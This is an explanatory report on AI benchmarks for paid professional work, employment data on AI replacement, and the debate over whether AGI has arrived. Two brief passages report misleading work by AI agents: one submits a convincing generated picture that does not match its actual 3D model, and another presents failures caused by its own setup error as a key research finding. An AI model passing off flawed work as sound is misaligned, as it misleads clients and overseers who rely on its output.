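A more ambitious trial in 2026 had a similar outcome. Huxiu reports that a San Francisco shop run by an AI lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind on rent and approved requests for time off without questioning them. Huxiu blames poor judgement. That fits the time off, since deciding whether a shop can spare someone takes neither difficult reasoning nor a long memory. The unpaid rent could have other explanations, such as a missed date or a lack of cash. The loss is weaker evidence than the AI's decisions, because many new shops run by people also lose money in their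 first few months, and nobody ran a second shop for comparison.

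## Tests on real paid work

Three benchmarks compare AI's finished work with a paid professional's, and their results differ widely. GDPval, from OpenAI, uses assignments from 44 occupations. By March 2026, a leading model did at least as well as an experienced professional in 83% of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses whole freelance projects, and the best agent in July 2026 succeeded on about 16% of them. The Epoch Automation Reports test models on work that Epoch AI's own staff do, and in November 2026 no model did it to the standard of an employee.

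All three tests include work that people have to judge, unlike most of the tasks behind METR's time horizons, which a program can check.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch Automation Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 assignments written by professionals | 240 projects that freelancers had already done | 11 tasks from Epoch AI's regular work |
| Judges | Experts in the same occupation, who don't know which work is the AI's | Trained evaluators and subject experts | Epoch AI's researchers |
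| Passing standard | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a client | Meets every item that an employee's work would have to meet |

### GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 and named it after gross domestic product. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task calls for a finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and takes a professional about seven hours on average. Expert graders compare a model's version with a professional's and decide which is better or whether they are equally good.

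A model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins or ties. Because ties count, a professional compared with an equally skilled colleague would score a little over 50%. For example, if 10% of comparisons were ties, each would win 45% and score 55%.

When GDPval launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at just under 50%, while GPT-5 scored about 40%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Today's best models are well ahead of GPT-5.4, so they probably score too close to 100% for GDPval to distinguish them well.

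On a literal reading, GPT-5.4 was already better than a typical experienced professional at these assignments. But the economics podcast Justified Posteriors notes that human graders agreed on which piece of work was better only about 70% of the time. Many verdicts therefore depend on taste. The podcast also notes that 2.7% of the AI's losses came from catastrophic errors, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. An employer would consider such an error much worse than a slightly weaker set of slides, but a win rate counts each as one loss.

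### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from freelance work. Scale AI says it chose this kind of work because each project has a clear brief, a price and a finished product. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for online work, and bought samples of projects the freelancers had already completed. They discarded more than half of these and added some from other sources, for a total of 240. Each project includes a brief, any files needed, and the professional's finished version. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and together the projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000. The researchers keep 230 of them private so that companies can't train models on them.

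The choice of projects affects how hard the test is for AI. The researchers probably made it easier by leaving out physical work, projects that required dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily check it in a web browser. That exclusion probably makes the test harder, since programming is one of the things models do best. Freelancers may also have sold the researchers their better work, which would raise the standard AI has to meet.

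Evaluators compare the AI's version of each project with the professional's. They judge whether the AI's work is so bad that a reasonable client would reject it, acceptable and as good as the professional's, or better. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 70% for GDPval. This high agreement does little to show that evaluators judge borderline work consistently, because nearly all the work fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would still agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²).

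The table converts some of the published automation rates into numbers of projects.

| Results published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

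Some reports, including Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026), give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that only 218 projects could be evaluated before the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1% therefore means 35 successes. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), adds that the 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%, which matches 38 successes in all 240 projects, so Fable 5 apparently succeeded on three of the last 22.

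With 240 projects, the difference between GPT-5's four successes and Manus's six could easily be due to chance. If the projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5's true success rate would probably be between 12% and 21%, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise since 2025.

Some of that rise is due to better harnesses and larger budgets. For the July results, the center ran the models in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, and let them operate programs by looking at the screen. The agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models, because it costs more to run. But Opus 4.8 had the same software and succeeded about half as often, so much of Fable 5's lead probably comes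 from the model itself.

These results are already out of date, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are stronger than any model in the table. Agents have also improved at computer use, one of their main weaknesses. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Today's best agents would therefore probably score above 15.8% on the RLI, but it is hard to guess by how much.

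### How the freelance projects fail

In the 2025 results, 45.6% of the agents' failures involved work below a professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed work. Tech Brew (2025) describes agents that submitted corrupt or empty files, skipped parts of the instructions, or produced inconsistent material. Bing Liu, Scale AI's director of research, told Tech Brew that agents were already good at writing reports, solving software problems and combining data. They struggled when a project required a lot of work with other programs or had an ambiguous brief.

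The July 2026 models made subtler mistakes. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring, with its rectangular stone replaced by a pointed oval one. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone had a crude, rounded shape. In another project, the agents had to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company from a voiceover recording. The newer models' animations were smoother and matched the sound better. But the Center for AI Safety says a client would not have accepted any of the three Fable 5 examples it published.

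The third example was a bathroom redesign, for which the client wanted a floor plan with measurements and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen block with no surface detail. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work and found out later that the picture didn't match the design.

Work can also look good but be useless. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, one of the RLI's creators, says an AI might design a beautiful window, but nobody will pay for it if the dimensions are wrong. Sehwag says the main problem is reliability, since agents can complete parts of a project but usually not all of it.

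AI judges miss many of these problems. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects (about 43), while people accepted 6.3% (15). For Opus 4.8, it accepted 18.8%, while people accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing them.

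The center blames the judge's weakness at using professional software. For example, catching GPT-5.5's fake picture required opening the 3D model and looking at its shape. This weakness limits how much AI can supervise itself on such projects, because an agent that can't use the software well enough to do the work may also be unable to check it.

### Epoch AI's own work

The Epoch Automation Reports cover far fewer tasks, but the tasks are closer to an employee's work. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave leading agents three tasks taken mostly from his own work, and the agents failed all three. In October, Epoch AI published a larger version with six models and 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and, according to Epoch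 AI, about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

Graders used a rubric, a list of things the finished work has to get right. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the top score, meeting 65% of the items on average. Hong and colleagues say that a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely automate a task, and that they would have rejected every one of these submissions or sent it back for changes if it had come from an employee.

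One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes was setting the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, too low in a small experiment on other AI models, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup first. The mistake is particularly harmful because anyone who trusted the report would be misled about those models, however well Astra had done the rest.

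Fable 5.1 failed more visibly at graphic design. It had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart with too much information for readers to take in. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. A brief can't list everything a designer should leave out, so this kind of task depends on judgement.

The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in November, according to Hong, although they had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model could therefore lead on many other benchmarks and still be unable to do this work unsupervised.

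These results may understate what AI can do at Epoch AI, for two reasons. First, the researchers removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If researchers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score could stay the same even as models take over more of the office's work. Second, the models had only one attempt, whereas a new employee could normally ask questions and revise a first draft. Still, 11 tasks from a single research institute are too few to say much about office work in general.

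### Partial credit and acceptable work

A rubric average gives partial credit, so a model can score well without producing anything a client or employer would accept. The table compares three invented models on ten tasks. Each task has 20 rubric items, and a model's work is acceptable only if it meets all of them.

| Model | Items met | Average | Acceptable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 of 20 on every task | 65% | 0 of 10 |
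| B | All 20 on six tasks, 10 on another, none on the other three | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| C | 19 of 20 on every task | 95% | 0 of 10 |

Models A and B have the same average score, but an employer could give six of the tasks to B and none to A. Model C has the highest average but, like A, produces no acceptable work, though its work would probably be quick to fix. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 averaged 65% and none of their work met the standard, so they resemble A more than B.

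Partial credit can also come mostly from the easy items. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments. A model that does only the first may meet half of the items and still leave most of the work to a person.

Small improvements in quality can greatly increase the amount of acceptable work. If a model has the same chance of meeting each of the 20 items and its mistakes are independent, its chance of meeting all of them is the chance for one item raised to the 20th power.

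| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 83% | 2.4% |
| 91% | 15% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Going from 83% to 91% multiplies the share of acceptable work by about six, roughly as much as the best RLI score rose between October 2025 and July 2026. The best agents' work may therefore have improved more gradually than their automation rates did. Another modest improvement could likewise raise the rate a lot. But real mistakes are not independent, and the last few items may be the hardest to get right.

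Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the RLI but found that some work, especially design, could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. They therefore had evaluators judge each project as a whole. To detect progress among failed projects, they also had evaluators compare two AI versions of the same project and choose the one closer to success.

### Why the tests disagree

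GPT-5 allows the most direct comparison between GDPval and the RLI, because researchers tested it on both in the autumn of 2025. It did at least as well as a professional in about 40% of GDPval comparisons but on only 1.7% of RLI projects. Neither score includes partial credit, so differences between the tasks must account for most of the gap.

GDPval and the RLI probably differ most in the type of work they test. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering activities that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. The RLI includes much more design, architecture, video and audio work, which agents have to produce with specialised software. A model can write a report directly because it was trained to produce text. To design a building, it has to operate a drawing program, check on the screen whether a wall is in the wrong place, and keep the plan,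 the 3D model and the pictures consistent.

The length of the work is a less convincing explanation. RLI projects took people 28.9 hours on average, about four times as long as GDPval tasks. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on longer RLI projects than on shorter ones, and perhaps slightly better. Agents can't transcribe music well, although it is quick for a professional, but they can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours. The longer projects may happen to involve work that suits AI, so among projects of the same type, longer ones could still be harder.

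Missing context matters more for Epoch AI's tasks than for GDPval's. In GDPval, the instructions and attached files contain most of what a model needs, and OpenAI found that giving models more context improved their results. Epoch AI's employees learn on the job what matters to their colleagues and what a good chart or experiment looks like there, but a model has to infer this from whatever documents it can find in a shared workspace.

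The passing standards also differ. A GDPval grader chooses the better of two pieces of work, so a model can win despite a flaw if the professional's work has a worse one. An RLI evaluator must also consider whether a client would accept the work, so one serious flaw is enough to fail a project. Epoch AI's average gives credit for each part done correctly. A bathroom design with one wall in the wrong place could therefore get 80% on a rubric but fail the RLI.

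GDPval is good evidence that chatbots are as capable as professionals at producing many well-specified documents. It is poor evidence about remote work as a whole, because it leaves out much of what freelancers do. The RLI covers more kinds of work but gives no credit for a nearly finished project. Epoch AI's tasks are the closest to an employee's everyday work, but they come from only one organization.

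### The difference between tasks and jobs

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the RLI and a similar benchmark. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that high scores would not mean AI could do digital professions from start to finish, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

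In the bathroom project, the RLI tests only the production of the drawings, which is just part of an architect's job. By the time an agent receives the project, someone has already taken the measurements and photographs and written down what the client wants. An architect doing the whole job might have to win the client and visit the house, and might discover that the client's stated budget won't pay for the bathroom they describe. If the builder finds a pipe behind the wall a month later, the architect has to change the plan, and if the design is unsafe, the architect may be legally responsible.

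One host of Justified Posteriors calls a similar gap the "meeting problem". He argues that even if AI can write a report or prepare a presentation, much knowledge work consists of coordinating with other people. A report may matter less for its text than for the agreement several departments reached while preparing it. An AI could attend meetings and send messages, but none of the three tests measures whether colleagues would trust its promises or accept its decisions.

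Jobs also involve deciding what to do. A good employee might tell a manager that a report isn't worth writing. In all three tests, someone else has chosen the task, and an agent can't improve its result by pointing out that the client needs something different. The tests also don't measure whether an AI would get better at the job over months, as employees do. An AI that could do every task in these tests might therefore still be a bad replacement for an employee.

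This objection has limits, because many jobs involve very little negotiation or planning. Someone who spends all day turning sketches into technical drawings does work closer to the RLI's tasks than an architect does. Employers can also reorganise work to suit AI by having one person deal with clients and give agents the resulting briefs. AI could then take over most of the hours in an occupation without being able to do any one person's whole job.

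### How AI can be useful before it can replace anyone

An automation rate counts only work that needs no further changes, so it can understate how useful AI is to a professional. Suppose that a designer normally spends ten hours on a project. The designer asks an agent for a draft first and takes an hour to check it. The draft is ready to use 15% of the time, needs four hours of repairs 50% of the time, and is useless the other 35%. The average project then takes

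1 + (0.50 × 4) + (0.35 × 10) = 6.5 hours.

The designer saves 35% of the time even though the automation rate is only 15%, mostly because of drafts that would fail the RLI. But if checking took three hours, perhaps because every part of a 3D model had to be inspected, the average would be 8.5 hours. GPT-5.5's fake picture was dishonest, and it also creates a practical problem because people have to check more.

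A client without the skill to repair a draft may gain nothing. Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called "autoflation", which is how much cheaper a set of projects becomes if each one goes to the cheapest person or AI that can complete it. Suppose four projects would each cost $200 from a freelancer, and an agent that costs $50 per attempt can do only one of them. The cheapest combination costs $50 + (3 × $200) = $650, which is 19% less than $800. But a client who doesn't know which project the agent can do has to pay $200 for four attempts and then $600 for freelancers to do the other three, which adds up to $800 and saves nothing.

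Failed attempts are expensive even for the best agents. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every RLI project, each success would have cost about $950, since it succeeded about once in 6.3 attempts. The actual cost was probably lower, because the center set the limit high enough that most projects would finish below it. But the median project price was $200, so the agent would save most clients money only if they could predict which projects it was good at or use its unfinished work.

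As people learn which tasks an AI does reliably, they can hand those over and keep the rest, as Epoch AI did with its basic charts. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as models reach the full standard on each, and they think the current shortfall helps explain why AI's economic impact has lagged behind its benchmark scores. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects future jobs to be radically different, with people and AI working together.

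## What employment data show about replacement

Employers have not replaced workers with AI on a scale that shows up in national employment figures. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. The strongest sign of replacement is among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations where language models can do much of the work. By June 2026, their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in other occupations. AI probably caused part of this gap, but nobody knows how much.

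### Why jobs are an indirect test of ability

A general AI could exist for years before it replaced many people, because companies would have to buy it, connect it to their records and reorganise work around it. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, compares AI to the personal computer. Companies invested heavily in computers in the 1980s, but the economic returns didn't become measurable until the late 1990s. In late 2025, 70% of businesses in the euro area used AI but only 7% used it intensively, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

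AI can also make workers more productive without reducing their number. If it halves the hours needed to write a program, and lower prices triple the demand for programs, programmers will work 50% more hours in total.

Widespread replacement would not prove that AI is general, either. Automatic telephone exchanges put most switchboard operators out of work, though the machines could only connect calls. Even OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work, is about how well a system does that work, not whether anyone uses it.

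### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", which is GPT-4's rating of how susceptible their tasks are to automation by a language model. Software development and customer service are among the most exposed occupations, and construction is among the least.

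Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (89/110 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported a 13% decline, but that estimate adjusted for changes at each firm. The simpler measure would have given 15% at the time, so the gap has widened by about four percentage points, not six. The gap may still be growing. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that young people's employment in exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of year-on-year decline.

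The 19% gap opened because employers hired fewer new people, not because a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. They left or lost jobs less often than before. Total employment in the age group fell by only 2%, since growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline.

Some details fit AI as a cause. Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude in different occupations, including how often they hand over a whole task instead of working on it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users hand over whole tasks, and did not clearly fall in those where users mostly work with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates have, than knowledge gained from experience.

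### Other explanations for the gap

The best-known alternative explanation is interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve raised by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet question whether AI is eliminating entry-level jobs. Both work at Google, which sells AI. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) summarises their argument that when the economy slows, companies stop hiring and fewer people quit, so newcomers suffer most. The timing supports them. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI was falling after rates began to rise but before ChatGPT existed.

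Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by adjusting their estimates for differences between occupations. The table shows how far young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed ones.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
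| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, because the jobs that depend most on rates, such as construction jobs, are mostly not exposed to AI. The measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect of rates on office work. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

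Earlier over-hiring explains some of the decline but not all of it. During the pandemic, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had erased the gain by November 2022. If over-hiring were the whole explanation, the decline should have stopped there. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology companies, which did much of the over-hiring.

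Education is the hardest explanation to rule out. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and in a second sample of firms it reduces the gap to 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, so something else may have hurt graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

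It is also doubtful that AI caused the earliest part of the decline, since the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 could do much less than later ones. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that with the fullest set of adjustments, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024.

Finally, the gap may be smaller in the country as a whole. The ADP sample consists mostly of larger firms, and exposed occupations are more common in it than in the national workforce. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In a large government survey it was about 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, where both exceed 20 points. There is therefore good evidence that young people are losing ground in exposed office jobs, but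 the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole economy.

### Studies that find little effect

Studies of the whole workforce mostly find that AI has changed little. SIEPR compared unemployment rates across occupations and found that since 2022 the rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points for the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, the most exposed workers should have seen the larger rise. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, writing for Brookings, looked at whether workers had moved out of the occupations most at risk and found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

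These results are compatible with a large effect on young workers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022, and about 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. Young workers' employment in those groups ended up 21 points below where it would have been if it had kept pace. That gap equals about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21). Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would be easy to miss in total employment, which also depends on interest rates, immigration and government spending.

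Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study comes closer to testing cause and effect, because it links workers' chatbot use to records of their jobs and pay. They found almost no effect on earnings or employment. But their data end in 2024, when the best models could not reliably finish tasks that take a skilled person an hour, by METR's measure, so the study can't show what employers will do with models that finish some tasks that take a day or more.

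Demand for freelance work may change faster than employment, since clients can stop ordering it without dismissing anyone. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20 to 50%, depending on the task, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

### What companies report

Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, mostly in late 2025 and early 2026. On average, 69% of the firms used AI. More than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

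The executives expected more change over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. Those are small effects for a technology that some of its makers already call AGI. They know their own firms well but have no special knowledge of how quickly AI will improve, so their forecasts may be too cautious.

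Estimates of the share of companies that use AI vary widely depending on who is asked and how. In a US Census Bureau survey, 25% of workplaces used it in late 2026, compared with 69% in the executive survey. The Census Bureau counts a shop with three employees the same as a large office, and small businesses use AI less.

Free Malaysia Today's *AI not hitting European jobs for now, says ECB* (2026) reports that European Central Bank economists studied 3,500 firms and found no overall difference in creating or cutting jobs between those that use AI and those that don't. They also found that frequent users of AI were 4% more likely to hire. This doesn't prove that AI creates jobs, because a growing company has more money to spend on both software and staff.

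The average also combines firms with different reasons for using AI. According to Cyprus Mail (2026), firms that used AI mainly to reduce labour costs tended to hire less and lay off more. Only 15% of the firms using AI gave lower labour costs as one of their reasons. If that share grows, the average could change even if the technology stays the same.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), another survey of executives, found little sign of job losses overall, but it did find that routine clerical roles were declining while relative demand for skilled technical roles was rising. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, and smaller ones expected modest growth.

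### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country with roughly 160 million jobs.

A company's claim that it cut jobs because of AI is weak evidence that AI can do the work. Blaming AI lets a company present a layoff as progress, which is harder to do if it blames falling sales or past over-hiring. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not AI takes over the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced layoffs, said in April that even if AI isn't replacing the jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles".

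Challenger's monthly counts of job cuts are also a poor guide to what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, a fall of 97%, even though models improved over those months. A few large announcements can dominate a single month, and the reasons companies prefer to give for cuts can change over time.

The total could also be too low because it leaves out jobs lost when companies freeze hiring or don't replace people who leave. The payroll data suggest that AI affects young workers mainly in this way. Goldman Sachs tried to include such effects with a statistical model, and in June it estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects.

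A loss of that size would hardly be visible in national statistics. In November 2026, the US lost 6,000 jobs, but the unemployment rate also fell, to 4.03%. Berger (2026) explains in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the two figures come from separate surveys with a lot of random variation, and that the workforce is growing so slowly that the country needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Low unemployment is good evidence against mass replacement so far, but it can't rule out losses in particular occupations. The unemployment rate also doesn't count graduates who wanted an office job and took a different one.

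Figures for individual industries are also mixed. Baker (2026) reports in *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report* that professional, scientific and technical services, which include a lot of work that chatbots can help with, gained 103,600 jobs over the year. Insurance lost 77,200 jobs, or 2.6%, and Baker considers it the only major industry where AI could plausibly have caused substantial losses.

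### How customer service has changed

Customer service is a good place to look for replacement because much of the work is text conversations about common problems. A chatbot with access to a company's records can tell customers where a parcel is or how to return a purchase. People still handle more of the cases that involve exceptions to the rules, angry customers, or problems with no written procedure.

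Many call centres first used AI as an assistant. In one large call centre that SIEPR describes, an AI tool helped agents with their conversations, and they solved 15% more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents improved by 30%. The most skilled agents didn't get faster, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. With a 15% gain, the same number of problems takes 87% (1/1.15) of the working hours, so the company could employ 13% fewer people or answer more customers with the same staff.

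The *Canaries Dashboard* shows that employment of young customer service workers has fallen noticeably since 2022, while employment of those over 30 has grown. If AI helps beginners most, employers might have been expected to hire more of them. One possible explanation is that companies have moved from using chatbots to assist human agents to having them answer the simple questions alone. Beginners used to learn the job on those questions, and the harder cases that remain suit experienced workers better.

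3DTested reports that the software company Salesforce cut 4,000 customer support staff in 2025, after its chief executive suggested that AI was doing nearly half of their work. Salesforce sells AI customer service agents, so it had a commercial reason to credit them with the savings.

In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting human agents again. Klarna kept the chatbot for routine questions but wanted customers to be able to reach a person whenever they needed one.

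## The claims that AGI has arrived

Some scholars and company executives say that AGI already exists. Four academics at UC San Diego made the most detailed case in *Nature* in February 2026. They defined AGI, answered objections, and argued that language models have general intelligence in the same sense that individual people do. In September, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Both linked it to GPT-6 Astra, but neither said what would count as AGI.

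### Two claims from 2023

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on an early version of GPT-4. They used a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists had endorsed in 1994, which includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, and learning quickly and from experience. GPT-4 did well on a wide variety of tasks, such as writing code to draw a unicorn, and the researchers concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. It fell short of their definition because it planned badly and did not learn from experience. They had also chosen the examples themselves, and Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor.

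Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further that October, arguing in an essay for the magazine *Noema* that the leading chatbots were already AGI. One of their reasons, as Musser explains, was that the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared the chatbots to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable computer from 1945 that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. A machine can be the first of its kind and still be bad at most of what its successors do, so the chatbots' mistakes don't refute this claim.

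### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks wrote the *Nature* comment. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing-test experiment.) Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their starting point, a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

They then reject four requirements that people often add. According to Johnson, they say general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, since even experts have gaps in their own fields, or universal, since no individual can do every cognitive task. It also doesn't have to work the way a human brain does or exceed human intelligence.

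No single test is decisive in their view, so they look for increasingly demanding evidence, as they think people do when judging one another. They describe three tiers:

1. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
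3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues say that the best models had already reached the first two tiers, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They don't require the third tier for general intelligence. AI systems have since solved famous open problems, so AI as a whole has a good claim to the third tier in mathematics, though no single public model produced all of the proofs.

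One weakness of the tiers is that the same result can be better evidence about a person than about a machine. A student who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also remember a conversation from last week and learn a simple job. Models' abilities are much more uneven, so a medal is weaker evidence of what else they can do.

No individual person can do everything, and that is a good answer to some of the evidence against chatbots. The best agent in July 2026 succeeded on only about 16% of freelance projects, but hardly anyone could design a ring, animate an advertisement and redesign a bathroom to a professional standard. The answer is weaker for things almost any adult can do, such as getting noticeably better at a new job after a month.

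### Whether good answers are enough

Chen and colleagues point out that people judge each other's understanding from behaviour and conversation, without looking inside anyone's head, and they want machines to be judged the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in a comment on Daily Nous, repeating Block's point about the lookup table and adding that knowing where an answer came from is legitimate evidence. A quick look is normally enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, but a shopper who knew that many people had been making convincing imitations would have to look more closely.

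Maudlin is right that a machine's origin matters, because a perfect exam score means less if the model may have trained on similar questions. That is a reason to ask for more evidence from machines, but Maudlin goes further. When another commenter asked whether good enough results alone could ever persuade him, he said no. But a lookup table is a poor explanation for a proof that nobody had written before.

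New proofs show that language models can solve truly new problems. This also contradicts the "stochastic parrot" objection, which is that the models only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on such problems.

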